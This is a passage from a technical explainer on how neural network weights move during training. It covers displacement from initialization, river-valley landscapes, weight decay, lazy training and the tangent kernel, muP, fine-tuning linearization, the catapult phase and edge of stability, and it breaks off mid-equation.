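Wilam also found that the weights kept moving after some of the model's behaviour had settled. In places where Python's grammar largely determines what comes next, the loss had mostly stopped falling after 4% of training. But for each of the 169 pieces of grammar he tested, the set of neurons that responded most strongly was still changing at the last checkpoint. Removing the neurons identified at the 4% mark from the fully trained model did no clearly greater harm than removing random neurons. The model's overall training loss was still falling, so learning on other parts of the text may have caused some of the change.

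### Older measurements on image classifiers

Most of the well-known measurements of displacement date from 2017 to 2019 and come from much smaller image classifiers. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports an early finding that training with small batches ended 3 to 10 times as far from the start as training with large ones. People took this as a sign that noisy training explores more.

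Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that much of the difference between small and large batches came from the number of steps. They trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, and tracked its distance from the start during the first phase, when the learning rate was high. At every batch size, the distance grew like the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps therefore only doubles the distance, whereas in a free random walk, where distance grows as the square root of the number of steps, it would increase tenfold. The large-batch runs stopped closer to the start partly because they took fewer steps in the same number of passes through the data. When Hoffer and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 images for as many steps as with small batches, and adjusted the learning rate and normalization, validation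 accuracy rose from 86.1% to 93.1%, compared with 92.8% for small batches.

Hoffer and colleagues explained the slow growth in distance as a random walk over a rugged landscape. If the barriers get higher with distance, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the distance after T steps grows only like a power of log T. But logarithmic growth is weak evidence that training crosses barriers, because it also occurs without them. For the loss e⁻ʷ, which always slopes smoothly downhill, gradient flow obeys dw/dt = e⁻ʷ, so a run that starts at zero reaches w = log(1 + t) at time t. Classifiers often have losses of this kind, because once they classify the training examples correctly, making their predictions more confident keeps lowering the loss. Hoffer and colleagues mention this second explanation in a later version of their paper.

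In *A Walk with SGD* (2018), Xing, Arpit and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and calculated the full training loss at ten points along each step. With gradients from the whole dataset, the loss after about 15 steps was lower partway along each step than at either end. Consecutive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions, as they do on the parabola with η = 0.15. The weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley. SGD with batches of 100 also bounced, but its consecutive gradients were less directly opposed. After 40 steps its weights were about 1.7 from their starting point, compared with 1.4 for full-batch training.

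Halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the average height of the bouncing above the valley floor from 0.0625 to 0.0102 in the first pass through the data, but hardly changed the angle between consecutive gradients. Smaller batches made consecutive gradients less directly opposed, so less of the movement cancelled out.

Travelling further did not always improve training. When Xing and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to the full-batch gradient, the weights travelled much further than with SGD in the same number of steps, but the training loss got stuck at a higher value. The weight vector's final length was 369 at one noise level and 443 at the other, compared with 82 for SGD.

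Displacement also depends on the size of the network and on its data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 until they reached a fixed target. As the layers got wider, the displacement mostly stayed the same or fell. The length of the starting weights grows as the square root of the width, so the displacement shrank relative to that length. Theories of very wide networks include strict bounds on this relative displacement. With more training examples, the displacement grew, typically as the number of examples to the power 0.25 to 0.4, so ten times as much data meant 1.8 to 2.5 times the distance. Networks that had to memorise random labels travelled further.

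These runs stopped when they reached a target, while language models usually train for a planned number of steps. Ding found that the larger Pythia models generally kept more of their starting direction in the matrices that receive a layer's input. This fits the older trend, but almost every matrix still moved farther than its starting length.

The distance between two sets of weights is also an unreliable guide to how differently the networks behave. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) measured how far an image network's weights moved during training and how much its outputs on the same inputs changed. A given change in the weights usually altered the outputs more early in training than late. The test error levelled off around epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the weights and outputs kept changing.

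They also trained one network from three random starting points on 5,000 images. The weights started far apart and moved further apart. The outputs started almost the same and at first changed in similar ways, but later diverged too. So networks whose weights are far apart can behave similarly, at least early in training.

### Travelling along the valley floor

If the parameters bounce between valley walls while moving slowly along the floor, the loss at a given moment can be a poor measure of progress. This may explain the behavior of a popular learning-rate schedule for language models. After a short warm-up, the rate stays constant and high for most of the run, then falls quickly at the end. The loss is higher during the constant phase than under schedules that lower the rate gradually, but it drops sharply in the final phase and often ends lower.

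Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a landscape they call a river valley. A simplified version has one flat direction y, along which the loss falls with slope 0.1, and 40 steep directions, each a parabola with curvature 1. Every step along the flat direction has length 0.1η and lowers the loss by 0.01η. Gradient noise of size 1 in each steep direction keeps the weights off the floor. In one such direction, the average squared distance V from the floor settles where the pull back to the floor balances the noise:

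V = (1 − η)²V + η²

For small η, V is about η/2. The extra loss is half of that, η/4, for each steep direction, or 10η for all 40.

| After 500 steps from a point on the floor | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss from progress along the floor | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Extra loss from bouncing | about 1.05 | about 0.10 |
| Loss compared with the start | about 0.55 higher | about 0.05 higher |
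| Loss once the bouncing has stopped | 0.50 lower | 0.05 lower |

Until the learning rate falls, the run with η = 0.1 has a higher loss, even though it is ten times as far along the valley. Lowering the rate at the end removes the bouncing, and the loss drops to show the progress the run had already made. The earlier calculation of steady and random movement also applies here, except that the valley walls stop the random part from growing.

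Wen and colleagues prove similar results for more general valleys. Progress along the floor depends on the sum of the learning rates, and the extra loss is proportional to the current rate. Their result for noisy training assumes a straight floor and noise that acts only across it, and all their results require a small enough learning rate.

They also tested the valley account on a language model with 124 million parameters. They saved its weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens (pieces of text) at a constant learning rate, and calculated the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, as it would be if the two points were on opposite walls of a valley. When they instead lowered the rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the start of the line to the end. Both results fit the valley account,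 but noisy training in an ordinary bowl could produce the same two curves.

They propose that the valley gets its shape because some text is more predictable than other text. In a small model that learns which names are common in each city, the total curvature for a city is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. Two equally likely names give a curvature of 0.5. If one name has a probability of 99%, the curvature is about 0.02. Near-certain predictions therefore form the flat floor, where a high learning rate speeds up progress, and uncertain predictions form the steep walls.

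### Weight decay and forgetting the start

Most language-model training also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With AdamW, this weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ before adding the usual update. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1. After k steps at a constant learning rate η, the starting weights contribute (1 − ηλ)ᵏ, or about e^(−ηλk), of their original size. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that contribution falls to 37% after about 33,000 steps and to 5% after 100,000.

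The same happens to every later update. The weights are therefore a moving average of past updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) point out in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. Adam's averages of the gradient and its square cover far fewer steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) suggests that the longer average influences which parts of the training data most affect the final model much more than Adam's averages do.

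When the learning rate changes during training, how much of the starting weights remains depends on the decay accumulated over all the steps, not on the product ηλ at any single step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) calculates this cumulative decay. For example, if the rate falls evenly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, about 22% of the starting weights remain, compared with 5% at a constant rate.

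*Power Lines* (2025) expresses the memory as a fraction of the whole run, B/(ηλD), where B is the number of tokens in a batch and D is now the number of tokens in the whole run. A memory of 33,000 steps is 23% of a 143,000-step run. The paper proposes that the best fraction falls as a power law in the number of training tokens per parameter.

Weight decay also limits how long the weight vector becomes. Consider a vector of C weights whose updates are mostly random. On average, each gradient adds η²C to its squared length, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ times the squared length. Kosson and colleagues show that the two balance when

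‖w‖ = √(ηC/(2λ))

For η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this is a typical weight of about 0.039. The vector keeps moving once its length is steady, but it now mostly rotates. With Adam's usual momentum constant β = 0.9, the rotation per step is about

√(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β))

or 0.1 degrees for these values. Neither formula contains the size of the gradient, so layers with large and small gradients rotate at the same rate.

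The formulas were derived for a random walk but also worked well in real training. Kosson and colleagues measured the rotation in an image network and in a language model with 124 million parameters, both at a constant learning rate. The rotation settled at the predicted value in every layer where multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't change the network's output. In such layers, only the direction of the weights affects the output, so rotation measures change better than straight-line distance does. Ordinary language models don't have this property exactly, though their rotation is often close to the prediction. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, and steps of the same length rotate them less and less.

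A steady length of the weight vector also limits displacement. If the weights start with a typical size of 0.02, settle at 0.039 and end up at right angles to where they began, the displacement is about 2.2 times their starting length, no matter how long training continues. The path length keeps growing as long as the learning rate stays above zero.

Weight decay probably doesn't explain all the confinement in Wilam's code model. With a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and matrices of steady length, a random walk would still move by about 0.84 times η√D over 25,000 steps, well above the 0.30 he measured late in training. But OpenCoder's developers didn't publish its weight decay, and the lengths of the three matrices grew by 81% to 89% during training.

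Even when almost nothing of the starting weights remains in this sum, they may still affect the final model through the updates. The optimizer calculated each update at a point that depended on the starting weights and all the earlier updates, so a different start could have led to different updates. The claim that the start fixes which solutions training can reach could therefore still be true.

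## Do large networks stay close to where they started?

By the end of training, most weight matrices in the Pythia language models were farther from their starting values than those values were from zero. This is surprising given the theory of lazy training, in which very wide networks move so little that they behave like their linear approximation at the start. If real networks trained this way, their random starting weights would determine which functions training could reach.

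### The linearised model and its kernel

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w for the input x. If w stays near the starting weights w₀, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, not of the loss. The right-hand side is the linearised model, which is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x, because the slopes depend on x. Each slope acts as a fixed feature, a number that the starting network computes from the input, and training only sets how much of each feature to add.

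Suppose the loss on a training example x′ is half the squared error, and the output there is too high by e. A gradient descent step on this example changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′; w), so the output for any other input x changes by about −ηeΘ(x, x′), where

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w)

The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how much a correction on x′ changes the output on x. Θ changes as the weights of a real network move, but in the linearised model it keeps its starting value. We can therefore calculate every later output of the linearised model from Θ, the starting outputs, the training targets and the learning rate, without using the weights. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that a process in which nothing inside the network matters "cannot be the crux of deep learning".

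Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the tangent kernel Θ stays constant during training when the layers become infinitely wide and the weights are scaled in a particular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this limit with a simpler model that leaves the hidden layers random and trains only the last layer. The tangent kernel is richer because it includes slopes with respect to the hidden weights, but those slopes are also fixed.

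### Why tiny changes can fit the data

Suppose a network with a million weights of size 1 has to raise its output on one example by 1, and the slope of the output along each weight is 0.001. If every weight moves by 0.001 in the helpful direction, each adds 0.000001 to the output, for a total of 1. The displacement is 1 and the starting weight vector has length 1,000, so the weights have moved by 0.1% of their starting length. With 100 weights of size 1 and slopes of 0.1, the displacement would also be 1, but the starting length would be 10, so the weights would have moved by 10% of it.

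Each training example adds one equation for the weights to satisfy. With many more weights than examples, there are usually many exact solutions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, describe the hypothesis that these solutions form a surface passing close to most starting points, and that training quickly reaches a nearby point on it. They stress that this is largely conjecture. Having more weights than examples does not guarantee a nearby solution, for instance if the output depends on only a few of the weights. But they prove that an exact solution exists near the start if the slopes of the output with respect to the weights change little over the distance needed to solve the linearised equations. In the linearised model, gradient flow ends at the exact solution closest to the start.

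*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that proofs of lazy training assume that the kernel is stable, deduce that the weights move little, and use this small movement to show that the kernel is stable. The proofs avoid circularity by considering the first moment at which the weights could leave a small ball around their starting point. Until then, the kernel is nearly constant, which makes the loss fall too quickly for the weights to get that far.

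### Laziness comes from scale

People often attribute lazy training to the sheer number of weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, show that the cause is the scale of the model's output. Their criterion compares two effects of a gradient step. Training is lazy if the relative change in the loss is much larger than the relative change in the model's derivative, meaning the slopes of its outputs. For squared error, this holds if

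‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖² ≪ 1

where f(w₀) − y is the gap between the starting outputs and the targets, Df contains the slopes of the outputs and D²f contains their curvatures. Now multiply the model's output by a factor α. The slopes and curvatures both grow by α, but the formula divides by the square of the slopes, so the whole expression shrinks by α. This assumes that the gap doesn't grow, which is easiest to ensure by making the starting output zero.

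This works even with a single weight. Suppose the output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1 and the target is 1. The exact solution is w = √(1 + 1/α), and the linearised model gives w = 1 + 1/(2α).

| Scale α | Final w | Final w in the linearised model | Change in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4142 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.0488 | 1.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

Increasing α from 10 to 100 makes the displacement about 10 times smaller and the error of the linearised model about 100 times smaller. Chizat and colleagues prove the same pattern for general smooth models that start with zero output. The displacement is O(1/α), meaning that for large α it is at most a constant divided by α. Over any fixed training time, the distance between the real and linearised weights is O(1/α²).

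Their theorem is about gradient flow on the loss divided by α². With squared error, multiplying the output by α multiplies the sharpness at the start by about α², so without this division the learning rate would have to be about α² times smaller. With the division, each step in the weights is α times shorter, but the same change in the weights changes the output α times as much, so the predictions improve at the same rate. A large enough learning rate can end the lazy phase, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

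Width matters because the usual ways of scaling a network tie the size of its output to its width. In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions times a scaling factor. If that factor is 1/√m, small coordinated changes in the neurons are enough to change the output, and training becomes lazy as m grows. A factor of 1/m requires each neuron to change substantially, however large m is, even though the number of weights is the same. Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, extend this to networks with many fully connected layers, where training is lazy if the starting output grows like any positive power of the width, whichever initialization scheme produces that scale.

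### What happens to accuracy

Chizat and colleagues tested the lazy regime on data from a small "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. A "student" network with 20 neurons learned from 15 examples with two-dimensional inputs. When the student's starting weights were small, its neurons moved and lined up with the teacher's. When its starting weights were large, it also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its neurons barely moved and didn't line up with the teacher's. In a larger experiment with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 neurons, the test loss got worse as the starting weights grew, until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model.

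Another experiment shows how moving only a short distance can limit which solutions training finds. A student network with 50 neurons was trained to copy a teacher network, using fresh examples throughout so that it couldn't memorise a fixed set. It settled at a higher loss with large starting weights than with small ones, even though three neurons are enough to copy the teacher. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model with too few weights to fit everything converges to a local minimum near its start, though better weights may exist farther away.

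They also trained VGG-11 on the CIFAR-10 images with values of α from 1 to 10,000,000. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off. To see whether more width would help, they multiplied the number of channels by 8 in VGG-11 and by 7 in ResNet-18, another common image network.

| Network | Ordinary training: training / test accuracy | Lazy training: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
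| Wide VGG-11 | 99.9% / 89.7% | 61.0% / 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | 99.4% / 91.0% | 55.0% / 56.7% |

After lazy training, the neurons responded to the same inputs as before, which confirms that these networks were close to linear. They scored below the 82% to 84% that other methods achieved with fixed features. They also did badly on the training images, because the linearised problem had so many nearly flat directions that gradient descent made little progress. The gaps of 28 and 34 points are therefore due to poor optimisation as well as fixed features. A specially designed linearised network in another study reached 77.4%, so lazy training probably reduces accuracy by less than the table suggests, though still by a large amount.

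Chizat and colleagues conclude that the networks that perform well are far from the infinite-width limit, though they don't deny that networks with standard initialization become lazy as they approach it.

### Does training search only the tangent space?

In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (johnswentworth, 2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed that lazy training describes large networks well in practice. The popular form of the lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network already contains a part that is decent at the task, and training strengthens this part and suppresses the rest. Wentworth doubted that a random network contains anything that recognises dogs. He suggested that the "tickets" are instead the functions in the network's tangent space, which are all the functions the linearised model can produce. On this view, training rules out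 the functions that don't match the data and effectively picks one of the others at random. He said he was not confident enough to bet against someone who understood the subject.

A reader asked whether this makes all of training equivalent to one update, and Wentworth answered that it is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slopes. Newton's method solves a set of linear equations in a single step, whereas gradient descent usually needs many. So the claim is about where training ends up and doesn't imply that gradient descent gets there quickly.

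Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed testing this directly by initializing a network, finding the point in its tangent space with the lowest loss, and comparing the result with ordinary training. For squared error, finding that point only requires solving a large set of linear equations. A commenter called interstice replied that researchers had already done this for infinitely wide networks. The kernels did somewhat worse than real networks, mostly on problems where simpler methods already worked well. The commenter added that the kernels could not explain feature learning, because the functions that individual neurons compute don't change during training.

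In a follow-up post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, interstice developed this objection. A network that learns to recognise cars usually develops neurons that respond to useful parts of the image, and these neurons help with later tasks. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, any such neurons would have to exist before training. Training on the first task can change the starting point for the second, but not the features available to it.

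Wentworth replied that combinations of neurons might change even if single neurons don't. Interstice accepted that a few combinations do change, such as the one that tracks the output, but argued that almost all the others stay the same. He then cited a study that applied a test close to Kosoy's to networks of ordinary width. The solution in the tangent space was less accurate than the trained network by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 points on CIFAR and 18 points on a subset of ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Making the networks much wider closed only part of the gap, and the weights departed from the predicted path even on the digits. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards interstice's view.

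This is stronger evidence than the infinite-width comparisons because it tests the linear approximation of the same finite networks. The approximation's error also grows with task difficulty, as expected if harder tasks need new features. Göring, London and colleagues report in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that networks sometimes beat kernel methods by orders of magnitude, for example on staircase functions, which build complicated terms out of simpler ones. They also find that existing theories mostly measure how much features change, not whether the new features are better.

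Some researchers defend the kernel models. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the models' poor performance to training with plain SGD. It describes an infinite-width model based on Adam-like training that closes the gap in its experiments. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, with a different definition, features do evolve in the lazy regime. These arguments make poor accuracy weaker evidence against kernel models, but they don't show that ordinary networks stay in their starting tangent space.

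### Wide networks that still learn features

Infinitely wide networks don't have to be lazy. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) attribute laziness to how the starting weights and learning rate scale with width, and the effect of this scaling can be seen in a single training step.

Our example is a linear network with two hidden layers of width n and output f = VWh. Here h is the list of n activations in the first hidden layer, each of size about 1. The matrix W turns them into the activations of the second hidden layer, and V combines those into one output. With standard initialization, the entries of W and V have size about 1/√n. We take one gradient step on a single example, changing only W, and treat the slope of the loss with respect to the output as 1.

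The slope of the output along the entry of W in row i and column j is Vᵢhⱼ. The step therefore changes activation i by ηVᵢ times the sum of the hⱼ², and that sum is about n. Since Vᵢ has size 1/√n, each activation changes by about η√n. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about ηn. To keep this change bounded as the network gets wider, η has to shrink like 1/n. Each activation then changes by only about 1/√n, so in the infinite-width limit training changes the output without changing the features.

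Yang and Hu's remedy starts by dividing the output by √n. This also makes the slopes along W smaller by a factor of √n, so a step now changes both the activations and the output by about η. The learning rate can stay the same at every width. For n = 10,000, the sizes are roughly:

| Scaling | Learning rate | Change in each activation | Change in the output | Change in W, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
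| Standard | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Standard | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Output divided by √n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The full recipe also rescales the first layer, whose features would otherwise stay fixed. Yang and Hu call it the maximal update parametrization, or μP, because every layer changes as much as it can without making training diverge. It is equivalent to the condition that Yang and colleagues later proposed on the spectral norm of weights and updates. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the highest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under standard scaling and stayed constant under μP, as predicted. These results apply to SGD. Adam moves each weight by about η, so changes that line up across n inputs alter an activation by about ηn. The rate for hidden matrices therefore has to fall in proportion to 1/n even under μP.

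With the output divided by √n, W moves by only 1% of its length. Each activation still changes by about as much as its original size, because the update is aligned with the layer's input. A wide network can therefore stay close to its starting point in straight-line distance without being in the lazy regime.

Yang and Hu prove that, for a broad family of scalings, every infinite-width limit that is stable and learns anything either learns features or behaves like a fixed kernel, never both. The proof covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinear functions, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. With standard scaling, the limit behaves like a fixed kernel, but finite networks do learn features.

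In the kernel limit, pretraining does not help when one keeps the learned features and trains only a new last layer, as is common in transfer learning, because the features are no better than random ones. Yang and Hu showed this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The names of American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit but were mixed together at random in the kernel limit. The feature-learning limit also did better on word analogies and on learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. Finite networks came closer to this limit as they got wider. The experiments used linear networks to keep the exact calculations manageable, so they show that very wide networks can learn features, but not how well a realistic network would do.

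### Which regime are language models in?

Language-model pretraining doesn't look lazy. Pythia's weight matrices moved so far and changed direction so much that a linear approximation around the initial weights probably didn't stay accurate. Pretraining also runs for many more steps than a theory that assumes a fixed number of steps was meant to cover.

Many models use standard scaling, though, which according to Yang and Hu's analysis should become either lazy or unstable as width grows. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) explains this discrepancy by the choice of loss function. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct answer. Its slope with respect to each logit (a raw output score) stays between −1 and 1, however large the logit becomes. Under squared error, the slope grows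 with the output, so one overshoot can lead to a larger one.

The paper proves that under cross-entropy, for a range of learning rates, the logits grow without limit as the network gets wider, but the loss, gradients and activations remain stable. The table above shows how this can happen, since with standard scaling and η = 0.01 the output changes by 100 and the activations by 1. In this range, all the hidden layers continue to learn features. Experiments with GPT-style language models and simpler networks, using both SGD and Adam, found this behaviour under cross-entropy but not under squared error. So the older prediction that wide networks with standard scaling stop learning features depended on a learning rate low enough to keep the outputs bounded.

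Individual layers can still be lazy, meaning that they learn only features close to their linear approximation. Hestness (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, reports that some scaling rules for deep language models leave layers lazy even when the same learning rate works well at different depths. A rule called CompleteP, designed to avoid this in every layer, made training 12% to 34% more compute-efficient than the previous best method. Whether a layer is lazy therefore depends partly on which scaling rule developers choose.

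Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, is a better candidate for lazy training. Chizat and colleagues' criterion depends on the gap between the starting outputs and the targets, which may be small for a pretrained model. In the one-weight example, a target of 0.01 with α = 1 gives the same final weight as a target of 1 with α = 100. The objection about features is also weaker, because the model already has features from pretraining. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can behave like training with a fixed kernel when a suitable prompt presents the task in a form the model already handles, but it does not always do so. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check on the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3-8B that supports treating its fine-tuning as lazy.

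Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning lazy by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, with LoRA, which trains only small additions to some of the weight matrices. The tasks were to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). They compared the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of a linearised model.

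| Task | Penalty strength | Displacement | Difference from the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings fine-tuning closer to the linearised model with little loss of accuracy. The results support the claim about accuracy up to a penalty strength of 10, but the evidence for the claim about linearity is weaker. On SST-2, a penalty of strength 10 made the displacement more than seven times smaller but reduced the difference in outputs by only 17%. A very weak penalty increased that difference even though the weights moved less. This suggests that displacement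 is not a reliable measure of laziness.

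## What happens when the learning rate is too large for the local picture?

In the linearised model that describes lazy training, squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, so its curvature never changes. If that curvature is above 2/η, gradient descent diverges. Real networks often train successfully even when they start above this threshold, because their curvature falls as the weights move. A network that trains this way with squared error must have left the lazy regime, at least for a while.

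### The catapult

In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) analyse a network simple enough to follow exactly. It has one hidden layer of n linear neurons and trains on a single example with input 1 and target 0. If u and v are the weights of the two layers, the output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is ½f². The tangent kernel for this example is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which is close to the sharpness when the network is wide.

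A gradient descent step changes u by −ηfv/√n and v by −ηfu/√n. Multiplying out the new values gives two exact equations:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Without the terms that contain n, the first equation is the rule for a parabola with curvature λ, and the second keeps λ constant. The terms containing n vanish in an infinitely wide network if f stays bounded. In a finite network they start out tiny but grow with f². The table shows a run with n = 1,000, λ = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.5, so the threshold 2/η is 1.33.

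| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −7.76 | 30.1 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 14.10 | 99.4 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.23 | 184.9 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 36.9 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 0.14 |

At first ηλ is 3, so each step multiplies the output by about −2. The loss rises to 370 times its starting value. By then f² is large enough in the second equation to change the curvature substantially, and the next step reduces λ from 1.52 to 0.56, well below the threshold of 2/η. The loss already falls during that step, because the term η²f²/n has grown to 0.83 and changes the multiplier from −1.28 to −0.45. This term vanishes as f shrinks, so the loss can't settle at zero until λ is below the threshold. In this run λ ends at about 0.12.

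The weights also travel much further than they would at a small learning rate. Their length, √(nλ), falls from 44.7 to about 11, so they must have moved at least 33. With a very small η, the same network reaches zero loss after moving only about 0.7.

The two equations also give the boundaries between three phases, with λ measured at the start:

- Below η = 2/λ, the output shrinks from the first step and the curvature hardly changes. This is the lazy phase.
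- Between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output grows until the curvature has fallen far enough. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase.
- Above 4/λ, the factor ηλ − 4 is positive, so the curvature rises along with the output and training diverges.

For λ = 2, the boundaries are at η = 1 and η = 2. A wider network still catapults, but later, because f has to grow to about √n before the curvature changes much, and this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. The standard infinite-width theory keeps the number of steps fixed as n grows, so it does not capture the catapult.

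Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on wide image networks trained with squared error and plain SGD. The curvature stayed constant when the learning rate was below 2/λ. At higher rates, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the curvature then dropped below 2/η. The upper limit didn't match the prediction. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, trained successfully up to about η = 12/λ, a limit observed in the experiments that the simple model doesn't explain.

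Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, prove that the catapult phase exists in a wider class of models. For a single example with target 0, each step changes the squared length of the weights by ηf²(ηλ − 4). If ηλ stays below 4, the weights can only shrink, so the loss cannot diverge. In ReLU networks that started with ηλ above about 4, the weights grew during training. These networks still converged, with fewer neurons active at higher learning rates, so something other than shrinking weights must keep them stable.

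During the catapult, a network can leave the neighbourhood of its starting point within ten steps and then train as a nearly linear model around its new position. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a small ReLU network at step 10 with its linear approximation at that point and continued training. Up to about η = 4/λ, the linear version reached the same accuracy as the real network.

### Training raises its own sharpness

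The catapult happens only when the learning rate is too large at the start. But in 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent usually reaches the threshold even when it starts far below it. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* describes a typical run with a Vision Transformer, an image network built like a language model. The run used part of CIFAR-10 and η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

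The sharpness rose for about 2,900 steps, a process called progressive sharpening, until it reached 200. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, further each time, as they would on a parabola that is too steep. The loss started to rise. Then the sharpness dropped rapidly below 200, the oscillations died down and the loss recovered. The sharpness began to rise again, and the cycle repeated. From about step 3,600, a second eigenvalue was also at the threshold of 200, and the weights oscillated along two directions at once. Despite the temporary increases, the loss fell over the whole run.

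This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found it across many architectures, and the learning rate sets the level at which the sharpness stops rising. In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (2026), a talk on these results, Cohen trains the same kind of network with η = 0.02, which lowers the threshold to 100.

Nobody has a full theoretical explanation for progressive sharpening, but the drop in sharpness that follows is much better understood. Cohen expects the drop to occur on many kinds of loss, and regards progressive sharpening as the part that is characteristic of deep learning.

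### Why the sharpness falls again

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the drop in 2023 by extending the Taylor expansion of the loss to third order. Suppose that the weights would be at w̄ without the oscillation, and that the oscillation has displaced them by a distance x along the top eigenvector u. The gradient where they actually are is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS u + ½x²∇S

The first term is the gradient at the centre of the oscillation. The second pushes the weights back across the valley, and overshoots if S is above 2/η. Analyses based on a quadratic approximation include only these two terms. The third term appears because the curvature varies with position. The gradient of the curvature along u, uᵀHu, is ∇S, which points in the direction where the sharpness rises fastest.

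A gradient descent step subtracts η times this whole expression, so it includes a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with an effective learning rate of ½ηx². When x changes sign, the second term does too, so its contributions nearly cancel over two steps. The third term depends on x², so it pushes the same way on both sides of the valley. It is negligible while the oscillation is small but strengthens quickly as the oscillation grows, which is why the sharpness drops so suddenly.

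A loss with three weights makes this concrete:

L(x, y, z) = ½yx² − 2y − z

Here x is the position across a valley, and the floor is at x = 0, where the sharpness equals y. Moving downhill along the floor raises both y and z, so the valley gets steeper as training improves. This loss has no minimum, so it can only represent a stretch of training. The gradient descent updates are

x ← (1 − ηy)x

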